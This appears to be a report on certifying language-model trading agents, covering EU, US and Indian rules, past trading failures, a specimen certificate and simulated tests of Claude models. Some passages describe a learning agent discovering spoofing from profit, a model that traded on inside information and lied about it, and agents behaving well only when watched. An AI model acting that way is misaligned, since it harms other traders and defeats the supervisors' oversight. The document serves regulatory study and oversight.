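The hypothetical broker could end up in the same position. ESMA holds firms solely responsible for the algorithms they buy, expects firms to understand them adequately, and wants contracts to let firms suspend them without the supplier's consent. The broker can suspend its agent with the kill switch, but it would find it much harder to show that it adequately understands the AI company's language model. If the broker claimed in its self-assessment that it did, a supervisor would also struggle to disprove the claim.

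### The crash of May 2022

On 2 May 2022, Nordic share prices plunged within minutes and then mostly recovered. About a year earlier, one surveillance expert in the British study had wondered whether kill switches still mattered, since sudden crashes seemed to have become rarer.

In 2024, two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined Citigroup's London broker a total of £61.6 million after a trading error. They said a trader had meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but typed that number into the field for units instead of value, creating an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it in slices over the day. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what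 the trader had meant to sell.

The system warned the trader with a pop-up that listed 711 alerts but showed only the first 18 lines. The trader could dismiss all the alerts without scrolling down. No limit rejected the order as a whole.

A certificate stating that Citigroup had tested this algorithm could have been true. The algorithm apparently worked as designed, selling whatever it received in slices. The main fault lay in the controls around it, which the annual self-assessment covers. The PRA found weaknesses in the firm's trading controls from April 2018 until the month of the crash, long enough for about four self-assessments. Either the self-assessments missed the weaknesses, or the firm knew about them and did not fix them in time.

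Idelson claims in A-Team Insight that effective testing would have prevented the crash entirely. A simulated market might well have shown that the algorithm would keep selling into a falling market if it received an absurdly large order, but only if somebody had thought to give it one. A limit on the total order would have been simpler and more reliable. If Citigroup had rejected any basket above $1 billion, none of the mistaken order would have reached the algorithm, even if the algorithm had been poorly tested.

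### ESMA's review and the AI Act

The crash led ESMA and the national supervisors to review pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024. They found that most firms had built these controls into their trading and risk management, but that firms often implemented and governed them differently, and not always robustly. By then RTS 6 had required annual self-assessments for about six years, but these evidently hadn't brought every firm up to standard.

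The ESMA briefing describes controls that would have stopped the Citigroup order. A firm needs its own limits on price, order value, order volume, the number of messages and repeated executions, and can't rely only on the venue's limits. A "hard block" rejects any order that exceeds a limit. A trader can't override it unless the limit is first changed after a thorough review involving risk managers and compliance staff. A "soft block" is a warning that the trader can dismiss. ESMA strongly recommends soft blocks but does not accept them as a substitute for hard ones.

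The limits on value and volume must apply to the original order as well as to its slices. If a firm checked only the slices against a $10 million limit, an algorithm could sell $189 billion in 189,000 slices of $1 million each without reaching the limit.

An examiner could test whether an agent's gate meets requirements like these, so they are better material for a certificate than a promise to avoid disorderly trading. However, they are guidance, and ESMA (2026) describes the briefing as non-binding.

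The EU's AI Act does not require conformity assessments for trading agents. It requires them before high-risk AI systems go on the market, but ESMA places algorithmic trading outside the Act's current list of high-risk uses. The EU reviews that list every year and could add trading later. The Act's transparency rules may apply to agents meant to deal directly with individuals. These rules might affect an app through which customers talk to an agent, but probably not the broker's market maker, which deals only with order books.

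Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI, so ESMA relies on the existing provisions of RTS 6. It wants national supervisors to look at how firms deal with AI in their annual self-assessments, and it expects firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

### The chief executive's signature in the United States

In the United States, the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. They must have controls that reject orders above preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders that look erroneous because of their price or size. Each year, the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls and procedures comply with the rule and that the firm has reviewed how well they work. The broker keeps the certificate in its records, and SEC examiners can ask for it.

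This certificate covers the gate, regardless of which agent sends the orders. If a broker replaced a fixed-rule program with a language model, the chief executive's statement would still be true as long as the gate suited the new orders. That is convenient when the model changes often. But limits on price and size would let through the 5,000-share order in the spoofing example, because nothing about that order is unusual until the market maker cancels it. The rule also requires procedures for complying with other trading regulations, but a firm can't easily turn a ban on manipulation into a numerical limit.

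According to the SEC's 2013 order, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had processes in place to comply with the rule, whereas the rule required a statement that the controls themselves complied. Knight's review was also weak. It mostly listed existing controls and checked that they worked, with little attention to what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. A chief executive who relied on that review could have signed the required statement in good faith without preventing the failure.

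A consultant in the British study thought that the SEC paid more attention than the FCA to harmful interactions between algorithms, while British reviews tended to focus on process, such as whether someone had signed off each step properly. This is one person's impression, from an interview before the 2022 crash.

### The dispute over source code

In November 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, tried to go further than the SEC by proposing Regulation AT. The rule would have made more trading firms register and required them to test their algorithms, install risk controls, and keep their source code in a repository that the CFTC and the Department of Justice could inspect without a subpoena.

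Supporters of inspection argued that investigators might need to reconstruct quickly what an algorithm had done during a disruption. Trading firms replied that the code was their most valuable secret, that copies held by the government could leak, and that regulators should have to obtain a subpoena to see it. Christopher Giancarlo, a CFTC commissioner who later became its chairman, sided with the firms.

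In 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise. Its staff would need a subpoena or a special request approved by the commissioners, and firms would submit annual certifications in place of longer compliance reports. The CFTC never adopted this version either, and withdrew the whole proposal in June 2020.

That December the CFTC voted three to two to adopt three principles instead. They apply to exchanges, which must have rules to prevent, detect and mitigate disruptions from electronic trading, put all electronic orders through pre-trade controls, and notify the CFTC of significant disruptions. The principles do not require trading firms to certify anything.

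An inspector would learn less from source code today than either side assumed in 2015. The inspector could read the broker's instructions, quoting program and gate, but would learn little from the language model's parameters, which the AI company holds. A record of the model's inputs, its outputs and the resulting orders would be more informative. Such a record could expose a firm's strategy just as code does, so the argument over confidentiality would probably return.

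### India's registration of each algorithm

India comes closest to requiring approval for each algorithm. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the Securities and Exchange Board of India, lets a broker offer an algorithm to retail customers only with the stock exchange's permission. Exchanges must test all algorithms in simulation, monitor their behaviour and be able to stop any of them with a kill switch. Every order carries an identifier issued by the exchange, so its staff can trace the order and stop one algorithm without stopping the broker's other business.

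SEBI treats the companies that supply the algorithms as the broker's agents and does not regulate them. The broker is responsible for complaints and for monitoring for prohibited activity. The exchanges vet the suppliers, and brokers can deal only with those on an exchange's list. Robinhood's American service, which lets customers bring their own AI agents, would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

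Customers who program their own algorithms need to register them only above a threshold of 10 orders per second, according to the National Stock Exchange of India's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025). Slower programs still have to put a standard tag on their orders. A program sending nine orders a second could place about 200,000 in a trading day without being registered. Speed is a reasonable sign of risk for a program like Knight's router, but a poor one for an agent built on a language model, which could make one very bad decision a minute and stay far below the threshold.

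SEBI has extra requirements for "black box" algorithms, whose logic the user doesn't know and can't replicate. An agent built on a language model would almost certainly be one. Its supplier must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on the algorithm, and confirm to the exchanges that it has done so. This establishes that a report exists, but not that the report is any good or that the algorithm behaves as described.

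NSE also requires suppliers' strategies to run on the broker's own servers, which gives the broker control over risk and keeps data confidential. It is unclear how an agent could comply if its language model runs on an AI company's servers.

It is unclear whether Indian exchanges approve algorithms or only register them. Tejas Khoday, writing on the website of the Indian broker Fyers, calls approval a "big misconception" and says that algorithms need to be registered, not approved. SEBI's circular uses the words "permission", "approval" and "registration" without clearly separating them. It requires simulation testing, which suggests a real examination, but NSE describes its procedure as submitting documents and then registering. Suppliers applying to join NSE's list also declare their own cyber incidents from the past three years, on their own letterhead and without an auditor. Registration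 resembles a certificate less when the exchange does less of the testing itself.

SEBI first planned to apply the rules from August 2025, then moved the date to October after brokers and suppliers asked for more time. Most brokers still weren't ready, so SEBI (2025) let them phase the changes in. Brokers that missed interim deadlines, such as the end of November 2025 for completing their first registrations, could not take on new retail customers for this kind of trading from 5 January 2026. The rules have applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026.

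Some brokers may be getting around the rules. Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026) reports that in November NSE warned brokers and suppliers against classifying ordinary investors as "tech-savvy" customers, a category meant for people who write their own algorithms. Brokers must obtain an undertaking from each such customer that they are eligible. The penalty for failing to do so is 5,000 rupees per customer, capped at 100,000 rupees (roughly $1,100), so a broker pays nothing more for omissions beyond the first 20 customers.

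Registration may not prepare algorithms for an unfamiliar market either. Lai (2026) reports in *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil* that in October 2026 NSE's chief executive blamed algorithms for turmoil in India's closing auction and said traders should retrain them instead of asking SEBI to change the auction. He runs the exchange, so he has a reason to blame the algorithms rather than the auction. If he is right, the exchange's checks did not ensure that the algorithms could cope with the auction.

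There appear to be no published figures on how many algorithms Indian exchanges have registered or refused, how long registration takes, or how registered algorithms have behaved since. NSE publishes a list of approved suppliers, which it updated on 3 November 2026. At least one black-box supplier, Stratzy, has been on the list provisionally since December 2025, according to NSE's *Algo Provider* (2025). IndiaLaw's *NSE Circular on AI/ML Reporting* explains that NSE's members must also report which AI systems they use, and that members using algorithm software must do so every six months. These reports could help a supervisor find the firms that use AI, but they don't certify that the systems are safe.

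The exchanges could produce better evidence more easily than most certifiers, because they can link orders to registered algorithms. NSE could count how many registered algorithms it later had to stop, and compare their record with that of customers' own unregistered programs. The comparison would have to account for the fact that registered algorithms may be faster and have more users. It would still be the first direct evidence of whether an exchange's registration distinguishes safer algorithms from more dangerous ones.

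## What a certificate for a trading agent should attest to

India's exchanges register individual algorithms, the American rule covers the controls around them, and Europe's annual self-assessment covers the whole firm. With an agent built on a language model, someone could also certify the model or each action the agent takes. The choice of what to certify matters because a certificate can be true and still have little to do with runaway orders, manipulation or simultaneous selling.

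### Five things to certify

| Object | Can an examiner check the claim? | Does it bear on the harms? | How long does it stay true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Only in part, mostly through the AI company | Weakly | Until the AI company updates the model |
| Complete agent, with its instructions, memory and tools | Yes, by testing, but only in the situations tested | Strongly | Until any part changes, which for the memory may be the same day |
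| Controls around the agent | Yes, often completely | Strongly for runaway orders, weakly for manipulation | Until someone changes the software or the limits |
| Process for building and changing the agent | Yes, from records and interviews | Indirectly | For months or years, if staff keep following it |
| Single action | Yes, against a precise rule | Only for harms visible in one order | Permanently, but for that action alone |

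The language model is the least useful of the five to certify by itself. The AI company can state which version it supplies and how that version performed in tests, but the same version could run a careful market maker at one firm and a reckless one at another. Zhang and Xu argue that certification should be specific to a task, so that permission to compare products doesn't also allow an agent to pay for them, but a general-purpose model has no particular task until a firm gives it one. A more modest document, such as a disclosure about its data and training, might suit it better. FIX, the standards body behind the EP292 certificate format, has recommended to Singapore's financial regulator that such disclosures resemble food labels, according to A-Team Insight's *FIX Trading Community Proposes Recommendations for AI Regulation*. A disclosure like this wouldn't show that the model is safe,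 but the broker would learn things that the AI company can now keep to itself.

Claims about the complete agent bear most directly on the harms, because the complete agent does the trading. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) outlines how a certifier might examine such an agent. The developer gives the certifier a working copy of the agent and a written case, with evidence, about how it behaves. The certifier then runs its own tests to check whether the agent's behaviour matches the case. The certificate lapses if the agent's specification or environment changes. Experiments such as *TradeGauntlet* (2026), in which two Claude models act as traders, produce evidence similar to that from the certifier's tests.

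That last condition is hard to apply to an agent with a memory. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) would tie a certificate to the agent's code, the version of its language model and the version of a formal description of the business it works in. A change in any of these would end the certificate, but a change in the agent's memory would not. Suppose the broker's agent notes that its shares sold faster after it posted a large buy order. The next day it reads the note and posts more such orders, while its certificate remains valid. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) warns that memories can shape later orders and become corrupted without triggering risk controls.

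Adding the memory to the list would solve this, but the certificate would then lapse every night. The broker could instead clear the memory at the close of trading. It could also restrict the agent's notes to fixed fields, such as the date of a company's next results, which leave no room for trading advice.

Controls are easier to certify because they are mostly conventional software and sit outside the AI. The American market access rule also requires a broker to have "direct and exclusive control" of them, so the hypothetical broker couldn't hand control of its gate to the AI company. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) calls using a second language model as a safety filter a severe regulatory vulnerability, and proposes formal proofs instead. That objection is convincing for a size limit, which needs only arithmetic. A second model might still be useful in surveillance, as a detector that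 examines orders after the agent has sent them and raises alerts, because nobody expects a detector to catch everything.

A process certificate stays accurate longest, but it is the weakest evidence of what orders the agent will place tomorrow. At Knight, requiring a second person to check every installation would probably have caught the problem with the eighth server. But staff can follow every step of a procedure and still approve a bad agent, and an examiner also needs evidence that they followed it. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor responding to a Financial Stability Board consultation, complained that the proposed practices covered what institutions should do but not how a board or supervisor could verify compliance. The vendor may hope to sell that verification, but its complaint is consistent with the British interviews, in which a compliance specialist admitted being unable to read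 code.

At the other extreme, a certificate can cover a single action. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes that selected actions carry a compact proof that they meet a formal specification. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a cryptocurrency agent that proves, for each trade, that its decision process matched its declared configuration. Such a proof never goes out of date, but the declared configuration may be bad. Proofs for single actions also miss harms that consist of several actions. In the spoofing example, the order to buy 5,000 shares, the sale at 99.90 and the cancellation could each pass on its own.

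A useful certificate would therefore combine firm limits from the controls, test results from the complete agent and dated records from the process. It would also treat the language model's version as part of the agent's identity. Proofs about single actions would mostly help in later investigations.

### Identity and operating envelope

The FIX format is a good starting point for identifying a trading agent. According to its field list, published by the FIX Trading Community, a certificate can record the name and version of each module, the algorithm's parameters, the instruments and venues in each test, and the test's result and failure threshold. The certificate starts as a draft, and an authorized person must approve it before the firm submits it to the venue. Another FIX extension lets brokers put the certificate's number on the trade reports they send customers, so an investigator could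 trace a trade back to the tests recorded in the certificate.

However, according to FIX Trading Community's *EP292 added to FIX Latest (Algo Certification)*, FIX leaves open whether an algorithm that fails one scenario out of 20 has passed overall.

The broker could fill in most of these fields for its instructions, quoting program and gate. For the language model, it could enter only the version name that the AI company provides. This part of the certificate therefore depends on a promise from the company, because if the company changed the model behind that name, the entry would be wrong and nobody at the broker would know.

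A certificate also needs an operating envelope, meaning the instruments, venues, sizes and market conditions for which it is valid. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes between evidence that is valid and evidence that applies to the current situation. Suppose the broker tested its agent on days when shares moved by at most 4%, and one morning a share falls by 12%. The agent is the same and its test reports are still valid, but they no longer apply. Shajari's system would then reduce what the agent may do, for instance by lowering its position limits, requiring human approval or only letting it make recommendations. It would also reject an order that the agent had permission to send a moment earlier but that had not yet reached the market. Shajari tested this with a simulated broker, which shows that the mechanism can work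 but not how much harm it would prevent.

An envelope is enforceable only if software can measure its boundary. Software can check whether a share has moved less than 5% in the past ten minutes, but not whether the market is in "normal market conditions". However, if every certified market maker had to stop at 5%, they would all leave when sellers most needed a buyer. Reducing order sizes beyond the boundary would be less abrupt than a full stop.

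### Objectives, limits and the kill switch

A certifier can confirm that the broker's instructions state an objective, such as "earn the spread and never hold more than 1,000 shares of one company", but this does not show that the agent pursues it. In *Monsters in the deep?*, a speech he gave as an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, Hall (2024) imagines a neural network called Flo that profits by predicting what other traders will do. Flo might learn that unstable markets offer the best profits and so amplify a shock when one arrives, but nobody would notice this on an ordinary day.

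Hall adds that developers often train networks on human feedback because they can't specify exactly what they want, and that this produces a reward function nobody knows. A certificate can therefore cover the wording of an objective and the constraints that software enforces, but not what the agent has learned to pursue.

Size limits are much easier to certify. To enforce "no order above $25,000 leaves the firm", the gate multiplies price by quantity and rejects anything larger. The examiner has to establish that the gate does this correctly and that no order can go around it, which was the weakness at Knight. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI agents that handle money, writes such a limit into the certificate. The agent's human owner signs a document that states the largest transaction the agent may make on its own, an expiry date and a digital fingerprint of the agent's policy.

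To enforce a position limit, the gate must count open orders as well as shares already held. If the agent holds 900 shares and has an open order to buy 200, it could end up with 1,100 without sending another order.

A loss limit often can't guarantee a maximum loss. Suppose an agent has a loss limit of $5,000 and holds 1,000 shares overnight that it bought at $99.60. If bad news makes the shares open at $80, the broker has lost $19,600 before the agent can sell. The broker can certify that the agent stops adding to its positions once the measured loss reaches $5,000, but it can't certify that losses will stop there.

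The certificate should state who can use the agent's kill switch, what it cancels, how fast it works and when staff last tested it. Staff should test it while the language model is unresponsive, because the switch has to work without the model. After the switch has cancelled every order, the broker still owns any shares the agent bought, so the certificate should also name who decides what to do with them. A successful test is good evidence that the switch works, but it could still fail if the venue's systems are down when the cancellations arrive.

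### Why "the agent does not manipulate" is harder to attest

The gate can check a $25,000 limit on each order before it is sent, but whether the agent manipulates the market depends on sequences of orders, their effect on other traders and often somebody's state of mind. Azzutti (2024), in *AI Governance in Algorithmic Trading*, notes that in most jurisdictions authorities must prove that the people responsible for the AI had intent or another relevant mental state.

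Wash trading within one firm is easier to rule out than some other kinds of manipulation, because the check doesn't depend on why the agent sent the order. The gate can compare each new order with the firm's own open orders and reject it if it would trade with any of them.

Spoofing is much harder because it depends on intent. Suppose three brokers each send the messages from the spoofing example, including the order for 5,000 shares. At the first, a trader programmed the sequence to lure buyers, which is spoofing. The second wanted the 5,000 shares but cancelled when bad news arrived, which is honest. At the third, a learning agent found the sequence by trial and error. The agent's orders mislead buyers just as much as the trader's program did, but an investigator might find nobody at the firm who intended to mislead them.

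An agent could learn this from profit alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Selling the 200 shares at 99.90 earns $60. Suppose a buyer appears within a minute 40% of the time, but 70% of the time when the large order is on display. Displaying the order then adds 0.3 × $60 = $18 to the expected earnings. The risk is that someone fills the large order, leaving the agent with 5,000 unneeded shares. If this happens 1% of the time and costs ten cents a share, the expected cost is 0.01 × $500 = $5. The agent gains $13 on average, so training on profit reinforces the habit even though nothing in the calculation represents a wish to deceive.

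*The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, by Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, points out that authorities can usually impose administrative penalties without proving a crime, though they can find it hard to tell legitimate trading from abuse. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, for instance, covers orders that are likely to give misleading signals about supply or demand. A certifier can test for an effect more easily than for intent, but would still have to decide how misleading a signal must be to count.

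A language model's written reasons only partly solve the problem. If the agent writes "post a large bid to attract buyers, then pull it", an investigator has something close to a confession, but the absence of such a note proves little. Azzutti cites research, demonstrated at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, on a language model that could trade on inside information and lie about it. Hall wants tests of whether an agent values compliance itself, "rather than just not getting caught". Both kinds of agent would behave well when they expected to be watched, so the test would have to convince the agent that nobody was watching.

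The broker also cannot simply certify a low rate of manipulation. The EU's AI Act allows high-risk systems acceptable residual risk, but Azzutti observes that the law on market abuse has no such concept and punishes even attempts. If tests found one manipulative sequence in 10,000 and the agent produced 20,000 sequences a day, the broker would be certifying that it expected to manipulate the market about twice a day.

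The broker can instead make claims about conduct that software can measure. Its gate could reject any buy order that would bring the agent's total open buy orders in a share to more than five times its open sell orders. With 200 shares on offer, this would block the order for 5,000 shares, whatever the reason for it. A minimum time before cancellation would also discourage spoofing, but it could hurt honest market makers. If a market maker had to keep an order to buy 5,000 shares at 99.50 while the price fell to 98.00, it could lose $7,500.

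For patterns that a gate can't recognise in time, the certifier could plant known examples among ordinary orders and count how many the detector finds. These claims establish that some methods of manipulation are blocked and others are riskier to use, but not that the agent does not manipulate.

### Explanations and responsible people

The explanations that ESMA expects from firms are hard to certify. Hall points out that one neural network can have several simplified interpretations, and that one interpretation can fit several subtly different networks. If such a difference causes harm, he holds the manager responsible for choosing a complex model over a simple one.

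FMSB expects practical limits on how far complex models can be explained, and would rather monitor their outputs. Its members would benefit from a lighter duty to explain, but the alternative has some merit, because people can compare a price forecast with the actual price even if they can't say which inputs produced it. FMSB also wants firms to establish, at a minimum, that a model gives the same output under equivalent conditions. Language models can fail even this test, because they may give different answers to the same question.

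More practically, a certificate could attest that the broker can reconstruct how any order was made. A supervisor might pick 50 orders at random and give the broker one working day to produce the news and prices the agent saw, the notes it retrieved, the plan it wrote and the gate's decision. These records would let an investigator find out whether a false price or a corrupted note led to the plan, though they wouldn't fully explain why the model chose it.

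Naming a responsible person is easy by comparison. Aldridge and colleagues note that regulations refer to decisions by "persons" or "firms", which leaves it unclear how they apply when an agent acts without approval for each step. FMSB addresses this by giving each agent an owner for its code and a business owner who oversees its use and risks. Nick Idelson told A-Team Insight that in Britain, the person who certifies an algorithm must also hold an appropriate regulated role. Naming someone doesn't by itself make an agent safer, but it gives that person a reason to ask questions before signing, because their career is at stake.

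This works less well for retail customers. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) reports that Robinhood told Finance Magnates that customers are "solely responsible" for how their agents are built and what the agents do. A customer who connects an agent she didn't write could sign a certificate, but she would have little basis for most of its claims.

### What Hall and Azzutti propose

A certificate could include much of what Hall calls for in his speech, though he did not propose one. He wants firms to test trading agents in a "sandbox", a simulated market with many agents, and to constrain them with closely monitored risk and loss limits. He also wants stress tests that search for inputs on which the agent behaves badly, because a tiny change in prices could turn a neural network's signal from "buy" to "strong sell". The tests must continue after launch, since further training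 can make an agent forget what it has learned and other agents can influence how it learns.

Hall's most distinctive idea is to train agents on the regulatory rulebook. He borrows it from Anthropic, which in 2022 described training a language model to follow a written "constitution". Regulators or venues could make such training compulsory, though Hall is unsure that they need to, because managers must already ensure that their algorithms obey the rules. He also doubts that one method would suit every firm. A certifier can easily confirm from records that the training took place, but needs the tests to establish whether the agent follows the rules.

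Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl propose checks both before and after launch. They complain that firms largely assess their own systems, which leaves supervisors without real knowledge of how those systems work. Under their proposal, riskier AI trading tools would have to pass stricter testing and certification before launch. Low-risk tools might be exempt, while regulators could ban those whose risks are unacceptable to society. After launch, firms would have to keep humans in control, make the system's decisions transparent and possibly validate it again. They admit that past and artificial data may both fail to represent a real market, and that regulators may lack some of the data they need for testing. They still consider mandatory testing an inevitable option to explore.

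In a later article, Azzutti bases the content of these requirements on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. He finds them more demanding than MiFID II, especially on technical documentation and the data developers use. The broker would have to document the agent's purpose, components, design and risk controls in a form a supervisor could read, which would be a clear improvement on a checkbox. The rules on data fit less well, because the broker can't vouch for the quality of the data the AI company used to train its model. Azzutti doesn't want to treat all AI trading as high-risk, because that would raise costs for harmless tools, discourage competition and use up supervisors' limited resources.

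Azzutti would grade each system by its methods, its capabilities and the harm it could cause. The broker's agent uses an opaque method and sets its own quotes, but only for the shares of 40 medium-sized companies. He calls the scheme preliminary and does not say how to weight the three criteria, so it is unclear how strict the requirements for this agent would be.

FMSB attributes risk to the scope and complexity of the task, so it would object to counting the method as a risk factor. Both positions have some merit. An opaque method doesn't necessarily make an agent more harmful, but it does make claims about the agent harder to check. It would make sense to set the agent's limits according to the harm it could do, and to demand more evidence when the method is opaque.

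No regulator appears to have proposed a certificate specifically for AI trading agents. The closest industry equivalent is a set of recommended practices for testing and certifying algorithms, which FIX released in June 2026 (Mondo Visione, *FIX Releases New Guidelines On Algo Testing And Certification*, 2026). The practices standardise how firms set up tests, report results and approve an algorithm. FIX's working group has since turned to AI, including how to test agents' workflows.

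Schemes for AI agents in general are less mature. The certificate in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* requires a completeness score of at least 0.95 under every applicable set of regulations, which no agent in the pilot study achieved. An agent could also reach that score despite a gap on the rule that matters most, such as the ban on spoofing.

Regulators are still collecting views. The CFTC held a forum on 28 October 2026 with a panel on whether and how its rules apply to autonomous agents, but the agenda contained no proposals (EconoTimes, *CFTC Panel to Discuss Oversight of Autonomous-Agent Trading*, 2026). The CFTC's chairman promised a "grounded" approach that day and asked the industry for feedback (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance*). Hong Kong's securities regulator plans principles-based guidance that keeps humans accountable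 (Srinivasan, *SFC to issue new guidance for agentic AI on rising tech adoption*, 2026).

### A specimen certificate

The broker can make its agent easier to certify by giving the language model less to decide. Hall understands that trading firms already use deep learning to find trading signals and then feed them into more predictable algorithms. The broker's model could choose only a spread between ten cents and one dollar, a size of up to 200 shares, and whether to quote a stock at all. An examiner could then check how the quoting program behaves across that range, whatever happens inside the model. If the program never shows more than 200 shares on either side, the agent can't post an order for 5,000, even if it has learned that such orders are profitable.

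The specimen assumes this design. "Provable" means the claim follows from the software or records, as long as every order passes through the gate. "Testable" means trials can support the claim but can't rule out exceptions. "Promise" means the supervisor has only someone's word for the claim. All figures are illustrative.

**Certificate for the broker's market-making agent, version 1.0**

Issued by a named certifier on 1 December 2026. Valid until 28 February 2027, or until a change that may alter the agent's behaviour.

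| Clause | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent consists of the instructions, tools, quoting program and gate whose digital fingerprints appear in the annex. | Provable |
| 2. The AI company will not change the language model without ten days' notice. | Promise |
| 3. The gate accepts orders only for the 40 listed shares and the two named venues. | Provable |
| 4. If a share moves more than 5% in ten minutes, the gate halves the maximum order size for that share. | Provable |
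| 5. The language model can set only the spread, the size and the shares to leave alone. It cannot send orders. | Provable |
| 6. The broker's written instructions tell the agent to earn the spread and forbid it to mislead other traders. | Provable |
| 7. The agent pursues that objective and no other. | Promise |
| 8. No order above 200 shares or $25,000 leaves the firm. | Provable |
| 9. The gate rejects any order that could take the position in one share above 1,000, counting open orders. | Provable |
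| 10. Once the day's measured loss reaches $5,000, the gate accepts only orders that reduce a position. The final loss may be larger. | Provable |
| 11. The kill switch cancels all open orders within one second without using the language model. Staff last tested it on 24 November 2026, with 160 orders open. | Testable |
| 12. The gate rejects any order that would trade with another of the broker's own orders. | Provable |
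| 13. In 250 simulated days that the broker had not seen, with other trading programs responding to the agent, reviewers found no case of spoofing. | Testable |
| 14. The detector finds at least 95% of the spoofing patterns that the certifier plants. | Testable |
| 15. Staff will review every alert by the end of the next trading day and stop the agent if they suspect manipulation. | Promise |
| 16. The broker can reconstruct any order within one working day, including the information, notes and plan behind it. | Testable |
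| 17. The named code owner and business owner have approved this certificate. | Provable |
| 18. Both owners understand the agent well enough to answer for what it does. | Promise |

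## What testing before deployment can establish

Four of the claims in the specimen certificate depend on tests. The boldest is that reviewers found no spoofing in 250 simulated days. A supervisor would need to know what those days contained, and how often an agent that does spoof would complete them without reviewers finding any.

### Conformance tests, replays and simulated markets

A conformance test checks that the agent's software works with the venue's systems. The broker connects to a test copy of the exchange, sends, changes and cancels orders, deliberately breaks the connection, and checks that every message gets the right response. This finds faults such as a program that treats a rejected order as still open. The test doesn't check whether the orders make sense. Knight's malfunctioning router might well have passed, since the exchanges accepted its orders.

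The recorded traders in a replay, or backtest, can't respond to the agent, a limitation Nick Idelson complained about. In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (2019), Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues measured the difference this makes by placing large orders in both a replay and a simulated market.

The researchers replayed an hour of recorded orders and, at 100 different moments, bought twice as many shares as other traders were offering at the best price. On average, the price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded course. They also simulated a market in which 100 simple programs traded on their own rough estimates of what the share was worth. They ran each simulation twice with the same random numbers, once with the large order and once without. With the order, the price settled at a new level because the order had changed what the programs owned and the prices they received.

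The second result is closer to existing models of how large orders move prices, but Balch and colleagues don't conclude that simulation is better overall. Nobody can run a real market twice, with and without an order, so neither method can be checked against the order's true effect. This matters to a certifier mainly because a replay makes an agent that trades too much look better than it is, since the replayed price soon recovers from the agent's orders.

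Replays of past markets can also mislead when the agent uses a language model, because the model's training data may include what happened next. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes a model that named COVID-19 as a risk when given company earnings calls from 2019. It also cites a study in which trading agents' risk-adjusted returns fell by 51 to 62% once the test moved past the end of the models' training data. Hiding names and dates is an unreliable fix, because models can infer them from small clues.

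A certifier should replay only trading days that fall after the model's training data ends. The cutoff date stated by the AI company is probably safe to use, since one audit of 2026 models found that their knowledge stopped three to six months earlier than stated. But if the training data ended nine months ago, that leaves only about 190 trading days to replay, and perhaps none of them included a crash.

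In a simulated market, the certifier can test the agent on as many trading days as it wants, including crashes, and prices can respond to what the agent does. The certifier has to show that the simulated traders behave enough like real ones. For the broker's agent, the simulation would also need invented news, because the agent reads the news before setting its quotes.

### Two language models in a simulated market

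*TradeGauntlet* (November 2026) tested two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in 1,680 simulated trading sessions of 12 minutes each. Once a minute, the model saw the order book, its own open orders and trades, and the reasons for any rejected orders, but no news. It then replied with new orders.

The experiment varied four things:

- The task was either to buy 40 lots (the simulator's unit of quantity) cheaply or to make a market while holding no more than 30.
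- The instructions gave the task alone or added a one-sentence reminder about conduct.
- The gate was off, checked each order separately, or also capped the total size of the agent's open orders on each side.
- Prices either ignored the agent's orders or moved in response to them.

The researchers tested Haiku on every combination, in 1,440 sessions, and Sonnet on a selection, in 240 sessions. All the sessions used difficult markets, in which other traders withdrew, a trend reversed or the price jumped. The same price paths recurred under different settings, so the researchers could compare sessions that differed in only one respect.

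Neither model set off a conduct alert in the buying task. In market making, every alert was for a self-trade, in which a new order traded with the model's own older one. A market maker could do this by accident if it had an order to sell at 99.90, raised its estimate of the asset's value, and sent an order to buy at 100 without first cancelling the sell order.

| Model and instructions | Gate | Market-making sessions | Sessions with a self-trade | Average lots both bought and sold |
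|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | Off | 30 | 10 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet, task only | On | 30 | 0 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | Off | 30 | 2 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | On | 30 | 0 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | Off | 120 | 2 | 13.3 |
| Haiku, task only | On | 120 | 0 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | Off | 120 | 1 | 10.9 |
| Haiku, with reminder | On | 120 | 0 | 10.5 |

"On" means the gate with the cap on total size. The last column shows the smaller of the quantities bought and sold, a fair measure of how much market making the agent did.

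Without a gate, Sonnet traded with itself in a third of its sessions. The reminder cut this to 2 in 30 with no detectable loss of business. For Haiku, which rarely traded with itself, the reminder had no detectable benefit and reduced its business by 2.8 lots a session. So a sentence that improves one model can make another worse, and a certifier would have to test the exact combination of model and instructions that the broker will use.

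The reminder may also have harmed Haiku's performance by causing more unreadable replies. Across all three gate settings, 45 of its 360 market-making sessions with the reminder contained a reply that the simulator couldn't read, compared with 4 of 360 without it. *TradeGauntlet* leaves these sessions out of its comparisons, which is reasonable for a study of gates. But a certifier should count them as failures, because when a live agent sends an unreadable plan, its old orders stay in the market.

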